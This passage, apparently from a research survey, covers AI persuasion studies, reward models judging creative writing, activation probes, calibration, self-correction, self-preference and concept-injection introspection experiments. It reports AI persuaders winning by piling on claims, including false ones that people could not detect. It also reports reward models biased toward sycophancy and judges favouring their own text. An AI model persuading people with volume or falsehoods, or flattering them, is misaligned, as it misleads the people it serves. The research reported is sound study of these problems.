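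Most of the evidence suggests the AI won by supplying more arguments. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

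The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell when a persuader gave them false information. Attention to the listener did not seem to help the human persuaders either. Those who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

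The slowed-down AI was as persuasive as coached debaters, although it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and they made an estimated four to five, based on the study's figures. If the AI had been much better than the debaters at choosing the right argument for each listener, its extra claims should have made it more persuasive.

A persuader who makes enough arguments might not even need to know the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that making more claims raises the chance of including one the listener is receptive to. With 40 arguments, a persuader can find that one by luck instead of having to choose, as they would with time for only five. This would also explain why o3's habit of revealing many facts worked on people but failed against the program in MindGames, where every unnecessary fact risked making another proposal more attractive.

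Some evidence suggests that models can tailor their arguments. In MindGames, o3's success rose from 6% to 65% when it could see what the program knew and valued. Using the same arguments every time cannot explain this rise, because the facts that worked differed from game to game. The rise from 43% to 94% with people who had their own opinions also suggests tailoring, but it rests on only 41 games and is no longer statistically significant when the researchers include games they had originally excluded. In the charity experiment, participants rated AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers, but this is weaker evidence because people who feel convinced may rate everything about a conversation more highly.

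The two studies are compatible. Models can use information about a listener, but they do not need much of it to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that this information contributed little to AI's advantage over experts. Because their correlation between claims and persuasion compares group averages, it cannot rule out that AI also adapted its arguments to individuals. Researchers could test this by showing arguments written for one participant to another who started with the same opinion. If the arguments worked just as well on the second participant, tailoring them to the first had not made them more persuasive.

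## Can a model learn what people prefer and what they find good?

AI systems can persuade people by supplying more facts, without knowing much about the listener, but to please a reader, a writer has to predict what that reader will enjoy. Language models can learn something about what readers enjoy in pretraining, since their training text includes reviews, ratings and arguments about what is good. In post-training, developers often add a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score how much people would like an output. Creative writing is a good test of what models have learned, because no fact or rule settles which of two competent stories is better.

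### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person chose. The reward model reads each answer separately and gives it a score *r*. The usual method follows the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that people's choices depend only on the gap between the two scores:

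*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will choose the answer with the higher score. Training lowers the average of

−ln σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)).

This raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The corrections are largest where the reward model had scored the rejected answer above the chosen one.

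Suppose that 60% of people prefer story A to story B. If the gap between the scores is *g*, the average loss on this pair is

−0.6 ln σ(*g*) − 0.4 ln σ(−*g*),

which is lowest when σ(*g*) = 0.6. The reward model therefore learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and has captured the split exactly. But a system that always picks the story with the higher score will pick A every time, and fail the other 40% every time. More training cannot raise its accuracy on this pair above 60%.

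The gap also doesn't show why choices are split. Everyone may be nearly indifferent and choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of people may firmly prefer A and the rest B. In the second case, someone who knew the individual reader could predict every choice.

Some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores. Three readers might rank three stories in the orders A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two readers would then prefer A to B, two would prefer B to C, and two would prefer C to A. A reward model trained on their choices would give all three stories the same score and predict an even split on every pair, although the real split is always two to one.

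### Whose preferences?

A reward model trained on many people's choices learns their average preference. That average can differ from what one person likes and from what someone with taste would judge to be good. Taste here means the ability to tell better work from merely competent work when no rule or fact settles the matter. For example, a comic story might win most of the votes in a competition but not amuse one reader and seem ordinary to an experienced editor.

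*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1982 study by Teresa Amabile, which found that expert readers agree closely when they rank creative prose and poetry. This suggests that taste may be consistent enough for a model to learn. Whether a model has learned taste or only popularity depends on who supplied the labels, and the main writing benchmarks differ on this.

### Predicting readers' votes

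LitBench measures how popular stories were on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. Both stories needed at least 10 votes, and the totals had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the newer story, so that it could not have won by being visible for longer. Readers had favoured the longer story in 65% of the pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

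One prompt asked for a story with a twist ending in at most 50 words. In the winning story, a woman draws back velvet curtains and sings to thunderous applause, but she turns out to be in the shower, washing her hair. In the losing story, Satan finally defeats God, but it turns out to be happening in an asylum. After reading 50 pairs, the researchers noted that winners often had a surprise or a clever joke, while losers tended to be dry or confusing but rarely had bad grammar.

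The table shows how often several models agreed with the votes. An untrained judge here is a general language model not trained on LitBench.

| Judge | Agreement with readers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70 |
| DeepSeek R1, untrained | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73 |
| Best trained model that writes its reasoning first | 72 to 74 |
| Best trained Bradley–Terry reward model (Llama, 8B) | 78 |

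A small reward model trained on the forum's votes therefore beat much larger general models from 2024 and 2025. Choosing the pairs carefully mattered more than having many of them. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1.03 million pairs that weren't balanced for length reached only 70% accuracy and strongly favored the longer story.

Fein and colleagues asked the untrained judges which story was better in some prompts and which would get more votes on Reddit in others. Predicting votes is closer to theory of mind, because the judge has to set aside its own opinion. The researchers kept whichever prompt worked best for each family of models, so the scores don't show how much the answers to the two questions differ.

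Fein and colleagues then tested their reward model on new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For each of 40 prompts, 10 to 13 people chose between the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 64. They chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time, a Bradley–Terry gap of only 0.26. That is a weak result for stories at opposite ends of the ranking. The stories may have differed little in quality, the readers may have disagreed with one another, or the reward model may have learned features of human stories that matter less in AI-written ones.

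### When both texts are correct

Reward models can look better than they are when one answer in a pair has an obvious fault. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench to exclude such pairs. Twenty language models wrote texts in 51 categories, from eulogies to science fiction. The researchers discarded texts with serious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were similar. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

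Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy across the two languages, and fourteen untrained model judges averaged 53.9%. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the accuracy of all seven reward models, three of which write out their reasoning before they choose.

| Reward model | Writes reasoning? | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | No | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | No | 46.8 | 51.2 |
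| Skywork Llama 8B | No | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | No | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Yes | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Yes | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 81.8 | 73.3 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models need to reason to judge writing, and contrast 52.7% with 81.8%. But 81.8% is the best single result in English, where the three reasoning models average about 67%. The second-best of the three scores the same as RM-Mistral, which doesn't reason. AceMath's developers built it for mathematics, so its failure on stories is weak evidence about reward models trained on general preferences.

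The table probably also contains an error. AceMath and Skywork Gemma are different models of different sizes, but they have the same average English score and the same scores in seven of the eight genres. Leaving out both English scores raises the average for score-only models only slightly, from 52.7% to 54.7%. The probable error matters more for the claim that larger reward models do no better, because Skywork Gemma is the largest and its English score is in doubt.

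The judges' scores varied widely around the average. On 1,200 pairs, a judge that guessed would rarely score more than 3 points above or below 50%. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7% in English and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%, so both predicted the annotators' choices clearly better than chance. The reasoning model o3 scored 48.1%, and reasoning had almost no correlation with accuracy across the fourteen judges.

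Scores also varied widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly on 80% of the English poetry pairs but 35% of the script pairs. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a sign that judges rely on superficial features of each genre. But the percentages are consistent with samples of only 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs. On 23 pairs, a judge guessing at random would score at least 10 percentage points above or below 50% about two times in five. Thirteen of the fourteen judges scored below 50% on the scripts, which is hard to explain by chance, so the judges may share a preference about scripts that the annotators did not have.

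Written reasoning lowered accuracy on LitBench, but the highest-scoring model on WritingPreferenceBench used it. How the models learned to reason may explain the difference. The LitBench models imitated explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with readers only 70% of the time. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% accuracy for a reward model that writes its own critique before choosing. The test appears to be LitBench, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.1% in both papers.

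### Choosing the best of four stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave models a harder choice. Each of the 1,133 items in its benchmark, StoryRMB, has one preferred story and three rejected ones, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored highest among existing models, at 66.3%. If its comparisons with the three rejected stories were independent, this would correspond to about 87% accuracy per pair, because 0.87³ ≈ 0.66.

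Several reward models did worse than guessing, and one based on Llama 3.1 chose the preferred story only 15% of the time. Existing models did much worse when the preferred story was by a person and the rejected ones were by AI. Training a writing model with such a reward model would teach it to write less like people.

Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. Some pairs were based on readership counts from Douban, a Chinese website. Others matched a human story with an AI rewrite intended to be worse, for example one that changed only the ending. A third kind matched two AIs' continuations of the same story, one written with access to the author's real continuation and one without. They assumed that the original story and the guided continuation were better, and checked each assumption on 20 examples. The version based on Qwen3 8B scored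 75.0%, compared with 53.5% before training.

The labels in StoryRMB began as rankings by four language models. Human annotators then checked the majority's choice, or ranked the stories themselves when the models disagreed strongly. The labels could therefore favour judges that share the four models' preferences. GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok had also written some of the candidate stories, so self-preference, the tendency of a model judge to favour its own outputs, may have affected their scores.

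A second experiment avoids the problem with the labels. Human annotators ranked 16 stories by Llama 3.1 70B for each of about 100 prompts, and each reward model picked the story it scored highest. Annotators ranked StoryReward's pick above the pick of each of five other reward models in 68% to 75% of cases, and below it in 14% to 26%. Training on stories therefore helped StoryReward pick stories people liked, at least compared with general reward models.

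### Do learned preferences carry over?

A reward model's accuracy on one kind of writing is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained a reward model on edits to AI-written text, assuming that the edited version is usually better. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), they report 74% accuracy on their own collection of writing tests, with support from a study of nine professional writers. Xia and colleagues found that the same model scored 24% on StoryRMB, no better than guessing.

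The reverse transfer failed too. Fein and colleagues ran their best LitBench reward model on five sets of texts from Chakrabarty and colleagues' tests. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four. A reward model that had learned a general sense of good writing should have done better. But some of the failure may be because Reddit voters and people editing drafts have different standards.

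Reward models also reward features that have little to do with quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear, even when this makes the answer less accurate or worse). They also found new biases toward the styles of particular models, and others related to the order of the answers.

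### Do models know more about quality than their verdicts show?

A judge model's activations may contain information that its verdict leaves out. *JudgeBreak* (2026) compares probes of model activations with ordinary judges in 95 settings, including creative writing, summaries, safety and ten languages. Probes on Alibaba's Qwen3 32B averaged 78.1%, while the best reward model or GPT-5.4 as an untrained judge averaged 70.1%. On creative writing labelled by experts, the probes reached 96% and the reward models 11% to 15%.

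The comparison probably favors the probes. The method used cross-validation to choose which layer to read, fitting on one part of the data and testing on the rest. If the probes were trained on expert labels from the same collection, they had examples of what these experts like, while GPT-5.4 had none. Even so, the probes won in only 43 of the 95 settings.

An accuracy of 11% to 15% is also far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Reversing the reward models' choices would give the right answer 85% to 89% of the time, so their scores are closely but inversely related to what the experts valued. This may be because the experts preferred human writing, while the reward models scored AI writing higher for its polish, as they did on StoryRMB. A probe trained on the experts' labels could learn to reverse that preference from a few examples, without learning in detail what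 makes writing good.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) fitted probes to human labels from each of eight benchmarks and tested them on other examples from the same benchmark. The table shows average accuracy for 50 open models on five of those benchmarks, none of which is specifically about creative writing. "Length alone" is a simple classifier that was also trained on the labels but used only the length of each answer.

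| Benchmark | Length alone (%) | Model's verdict (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68 | 91 |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80 | 46 | 85 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 70 | 76 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 62 | 63 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58 | 56 |

The probe's advantage is large only where a surface feature predicts the right answer. In LLMBar, the better-looking answer is the worse one by design, so a probe could succeed by learning to prefer short answers. Removing the influence of length and eight other surface features lowered the probe's accuracy from 85% to 69%, compared with 51% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe therefore still detected some information about quality that the models' verdicts did not reflect. On Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, the probe added almost nothing or did slightly worse.

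Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared methods that used equal numbers of human labels. With 256 labels each, probes averaged 68% and a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position averaged 62%. In another comparison, probes raised accuracy from 55% to 63%, but fine-tuning a small set of added weights raised it to 72%. Probes take little compute to train, but other methods sometimes reach higher accuracy with the same number of labels.

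Other work suggests that human labels are not essential. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, used models from four families and six datasets on text quality and common sense. Probes predicted preferences better than asking the models did, even when the probes were unsupervised (trained without human labels). *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) likewise found that probes recover useful signals about quality when a judge's output probabilities are poorly calibrated.

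As with beliefs, a probe can find information about quality that the model does not use. Mukherjee and Sitaram changed models' verdicts by editing their activations, but they do not claim that the models relied on the information the probes found.

A model's writing can also change without a matching change in its judgments. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made small open models' own writing more predictable but barely shifted their judgments toward predictable writing. At several stages of training, the models wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories written by another family of models. The researchers measured how strongly each judge favoured the more predictable story. They read each judgment from the probability of the next word, so they could include base models.

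### How much does disagreement limit accuracy?

If people disagree, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone will be wrong about some of them. If a share *p* of people prefer A to B, the best such prediction matches a randomly chosen person's choice with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Two randomly chosen people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is lower unless the population is evenly split or unanimous.

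| Share who prefer A | Two people agree | Best possible prediction of one person |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 51% | 57% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 77% | 65% | 77% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

Agreement between people is not a strict limit on a model's accuracy. On MT-Bench, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe agreed with the human labels 75.6% of the time, while people agreed with one another only 64.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, 64.6% agreement would mean that people split 77 to 23 on each pair, so a model that picked the majority's choice could match one person's label up to 77% of the time. If the labels record a majority vote, a model could in principle match all of them.

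*JudgeBreak* reports that every method stayed near chance where annotators disagreed about quality, with a maximum of 57% on two sets: PRISM, which contains preferences from different cultures, and a set that used criteria for creativity from Chatbot Arena. Annotators typically splitting 57 to 43 would produce this figure, but so would careless labelling or a pattern in people's preferences that all the methods missed. Asking the same people twice would help separate these explanations. If they repeated their choices but still differed from one another, the labels would be reliable, and a model could do better by learning about each person.

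### One person's preferences

Suppose that 60% of readers like twist endings, 40% like quiet ones, and everyone chooses the kind they like nine times out of ten. Readers will then choose twist endings 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). A system that has only this average can predict at most 58% of choices correctly, while one that also has each reader's type can reach 90%. Accuracy across a population can therefore be as low as 57% even when each person is easy to predict.

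The system can infer the reader's type from earlier choices. If a reader picks a quiet ending once, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(likes quiet endings | one quiet choice) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86,

and a second quiet choice raises this to 98%. This is the same reasoning by which an observer infers a student's favourite food from the truck she walks past. It requires an attribution of desire to a particular person, which makes it closer to theory of mind than predicting the average is.

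Real readers differ in many ways, and a model sees only a few of their choices, so it has to work out which differences matter. Earlier results give some reason to doubt that models do this well unprompted. GPT-4o's inferences about what someone liked were inconsistent across settings, and o3 asked human listeners almost no questions about what they valued. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) is an early example of work on judges for individual people. The writing benchmarks can't measure progress on this, because each pair has the same right answer for everyone.

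### Taste in research ideas

Scientists also use the word "taste" for the ability to recognise which questions are worth pursuing. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. It draws on the philosopher David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. The paper treats the scientific community as those judges and citations as their verdict.

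The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model, Scientific Judge, to compare two papers. It writes its own criteria and reasoning before it chooses, and learns from signals such as which paper received more citations. A second model, Scientific Thinker, learns to propose ideas using Scientific Judge's judgments as a guide. The researchers report that its ideas received higher ratings for potential impact than those of the models they compared it with.

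Citations come from people who know the subject, so they are a better sign of expert opinion than Reddit votes. But researchers also cite papers because the topic is fashionable, the author is famous or the method is convenient. A model could predict citations by recognising popular topics, much as a reward model can predict votes by measuring length. Comparing papers from the same field and year would remove some of these advantages, but not the advantage of having a famous author.

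Citations also reflect the average judgment of a field, and scientists with good taste sometimes disagree with their field and turn out to be right. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) focuses on the taste of individual scientists. Citations also can't be used to judge newly proposed ideas, because nobody has pursued or cited them yet. High ratings for Scientific Thinker's proposals are predictions of impact that only later research can test.

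## Can a model tell that its own output is poor?

A person who notices that her own draft is bad has a standard, applies it to her own text, and sees the shortfall before anyone points it out. A language model could fail at any of these steps. The best model judges in the writing benchmarks have at least part of a standard, since they predict readers' choices better than chance. But they mostly judge text written by people or other models, and only when asked.

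A model can more easily tell that its output is poor when a fixed procedure can check the work. It can redo a sum or run a program to check its answer, but no procedure can show that a joke won't be funny. Most research on self-assessment uses checkable work, so it reveals more about whether models find their own errors than about whether they have taste.

### Confidence in checkable answers

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by asking a model whether its own answers were true. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research confirmed that models carry useful information about what they know, but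 found that their stated confidence tends to be much higher than their accuracy.

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some required precise calculation, while others had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Each model stated the probability *p* that its answer was right. The researchers used a simple form of the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% will score, on average,

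0.25 × (0.75)² + 0.75 × (0.25)² = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 (lower is better), but five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as self-knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time, so varying its confidence improved its score by just over a quarter. A human volunteer with internet access was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105, about half of what a constant 70.5% would have scored. This volunteer was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at judging which answers to doubt, though one person is a weak basis for comparison.

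More reasoning does not reliably improve calibration. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they attempted a problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less well calibrated afterwards. Working through a flawed argument may make a model more confident in the wrong answer.

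In a much harder test in August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then spent about three weeks attempting them. The researchers removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance (%) | Solved (%) |
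|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5 | 4.8 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1 | 5.3 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4 | 17.6 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5 | 37.5 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0 | 0.0 |

The forecasts implied about 54 solutions, and the model found 9. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The model repeatedly treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as nearly a proof. The selection of problems probably made the overconfidence look worse, because a model that picks the problems it rates most solvable will pick many it has overrated.

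The forecasts were still useful for ranking. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. This figure is uncertain because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of linked problems. The difference between ranking and calibration also matters for writing, because a model that can only rank its drafts can pick the best of five but can't tell whether that draft is good enough to show anyone.

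Overconfidence also affects models that answer questions by searching through material. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six developers routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often, and none declined to answer. When the evidence was buried, about half of the wrong answers had reported confidence above 80%, according to the study's provisional corrected scoring. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), however, reports that calibration training made a model much less confident in its wrong answers without making its reasoning less accurate.

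### Finding and fixing errors

A model that doubts an answer can try to improve it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses "intrinsic self-correction" to mean revision without help from tools, people or the correct answer. Such help can improve results even when the model can't find its own mistakes. For example, if researchers ask for a revision only when an answer is wrong, accuracy can rise but not fall.

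In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they had no outside feedback. As *AhaPro* (2026) notes in its review of this research, revision may even replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose a model is right with probability *a*, spoils a share *b* of its right answers when it revises, and fixes a share *f* of its wrong ones. Its accuracy after revision is

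*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

If a model is right 80% of the time, and revision spoils 10% of its right answers and fixes 30% of its wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 78%. Revision helps only if *f*/*b* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *f* is the share of wrong answers it fixes and *b* is the share of right answers it spoils. This threshold is 4 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time, so a more accurate model has to be more selective about what it changes. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) therefore examines whether signals available before a revision can help decide when to attempt one.

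Reasoning models do much of their correcting before they finish an answer. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that extra rounds of self-correction only marginally improved models such as DeepSeek-V3, which it classes as a reasoning model. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could recover from errors planted in their reasoning. All of them could to some extent, but only DeepSeek R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy.

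*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studied a blind spot in which a model corrects an error in someone else's text but not the same error in its own. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and adding the word "Wait" to other models' answers removed much of it. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Model without reasoning | As it is | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
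|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

The word "Wait" gives no information about the error or how to fix it, so the models could find many of their errors but didn't start looking. Similarly, GPT-4o often failed to use what it knew about Mary until researchers reminded it. The table doesn't show how often the same word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Like the true-belief control, a test with correct answers would expose a model that simply assumes something is wrong.

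### Improving a good sentence

In matters of taste, researchers can check whether a model meets its own standard without deciding what the right standard is. They have the model score a well-written sentence from 1 to 100, rewrite it to make it better, and score the rewrite in the same way. If the model gives 82 to "The town had one bridge, and everyone had an opinion about it" and 74 to its rewrite, "The town's lone bridge groaned beneath the weight of opinion", it has made the sentence worse by its own scoring.

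A model could score its own rewrites lower than the originals because it has a stable standard but can't write to it, or because its scores don't reflect a stable standard. Scoring each sentence several times would help to separate these explanations. If the scores hardly vary and the rewrites still score lower, the model recognises better writing than it produces. Larger rewrites can gain or lose more than smaller ones, so requiring every model to change exactly three words makes the comparison fairer.

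Consistency would not prove that a model has taste. A model that favored every rewrite it produced would raise its score every time, so researchers would still have to compare its preferences with those of readers. Because researchers ask the model for a score, the test also can't show whether the model would notice a bad rewrite unprompted.

### Is judging easier than writing?

In writing, it may take much of the same knowledge to see that an ending is predictable as to think of a better one. People often assume that good work is easier to recognise than to produce, and this is true of a jigsaw puzzle, where anyone can see that the last piece fits.

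How much a model gains from judging its own drafts depends on how well it judges. Suppose that each draft is good with probability *q*, and that the model picks the good one with probability *a* when only one of two drafts is good. The chance that it ends up with a good draft is

*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)*a*.

If *q* is 0.3, a perfect judge raises the chance from 30% to 51%. A judge that is right 78% of the time, like the best reward model on LitBench, raises it to 42%. A judge that is right 54% of the time, roughly the average for untrained judges on WritingPreferenceBench, raises it to only 32%. These examples assume that a model judges its own drafts as accurately as it judges other writing.

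Poor judgment can also waste effort on work that can be checked. *AhaPro* cites 2025 research on mathematical reasoning in which models searched through many partial solutions. Searching longer had limited benefit because candidates were ranked badly and valid ones were discarded.

### Self-preference

A model may also rate its own writing more favorably than other writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that model judges can distinguish their own text from text by people and other models, and that a preference for their own text biases their evaluations. To measure both recognition and preference, researchers can show a model pairs of texts, one of which is its own, and ask which is better and which it wrote.

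It is hard to tell whether a model prefers its own text out of bias, because a strong model's text may be better. Suppose model A prefers its own story to model B's in 70% of pairs, while readers prefer A's story in 60%. Judging by these totals, bias would explain at most 10 points of A's preference. But mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals, so it is more informative to take only the pairs in which readers preferred B's story and count how often A still chose its own. A third model should judge the same pairs. If it makes the same mistakes, A probably has a taste that models share and readers don't, rather than a bias towards its own text.

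A study by Wataoka and colleagues, also from 2024, suggests that much of the preference comes from familiarity. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is exp(average of −ln *p*) over the tokens of a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, and at 0.25 it would be 4. Judges favoured text with low perplexity regardless of who wrote it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model chose the words by their probability.

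A judge that favours what it would have written itself will tend to approve its own first draft, including the faults, even if the author's name is hidden. This effect may not be large in every model, because post-training barely shifted small open models' judgments toward predictable stories.

### Recognising its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signs of self-recognition in how certain a model is about the next token. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

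*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

summed over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain and about 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely. Each of five post-trained models had lower entropy when it read its own answers than when it read another model's answers to the same prompts. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. A base model showed almost no difference.

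In OLMo 3, the effect first appeared after instruction tuning, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After preference tuning, it also appeared when the same text was in the user's turn or outside a conversation. Something about post-training therefore makes a model treat its own text differently. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes this as recognition of the Assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes, and reports that a model can identify its own text very accurately from a sentence or two.

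Models can also report when part of their answer was written by someone else. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food, but started its answer with "Haggis is". When they asked whether someone had supplied the beginning, the model usually answered yes. When they replaced its stored activations for the question with those for "Describe haggis", it stopped reporting interference. The model had apparently compared its answer with its intended topic. This explicit report relied on a different mechanism from the change in entropy.

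A model that compared its output with its intentions would catch an answer on the wrong topic, but not a dull story that it had intended to write. Low entropy in the model's predictions doesn't indicate quality either, because a model may assign high probability to the ending of a cliché.

### Injecting a concept

Introspection, the ability to observe one's own thoughts, would give a model another source of information about its work. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a test for it that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025. Researchers add a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations while it reads something unrelated. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

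In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named a concept injected into their activations about 20% of the time, when the layer and strength of the injection were right. They often reported it before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. In another test, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, and the model later described it as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable and usually fails.

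Later experiments suggest that models detect an injected concept much better than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At its best layer, Alibaba's Qwen3 detected 54% of the injections, but it named at most 14% correctly at any layer. It reported no injection in any of 30 control trials. When it named the wrong concept, the answer was "apple" three-quarters of the time. These percentages exclude incoherent answers. The injections also led Qwen3 to make false claims, such as that it felt as though it had hands.

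Other work suggests that the content of the injection matters more. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a model's responses carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts researchers had injected. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly would take log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. But injecting a concept also makes the model more likely to say the corresponding word, so it can answer correctly without introspecting.

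Post-training also affects how well models detect injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a base version of Google's Gemma 3 claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The post-trained version made no false claims but detected only 10.8% of injections at one strength. When the researchers removed the direction in the model's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. A writer needs to notice problems unprompted, and models did worse in a test closer to that, when the researchers asked only whether they noticed anything unusual and didn't mention injections.

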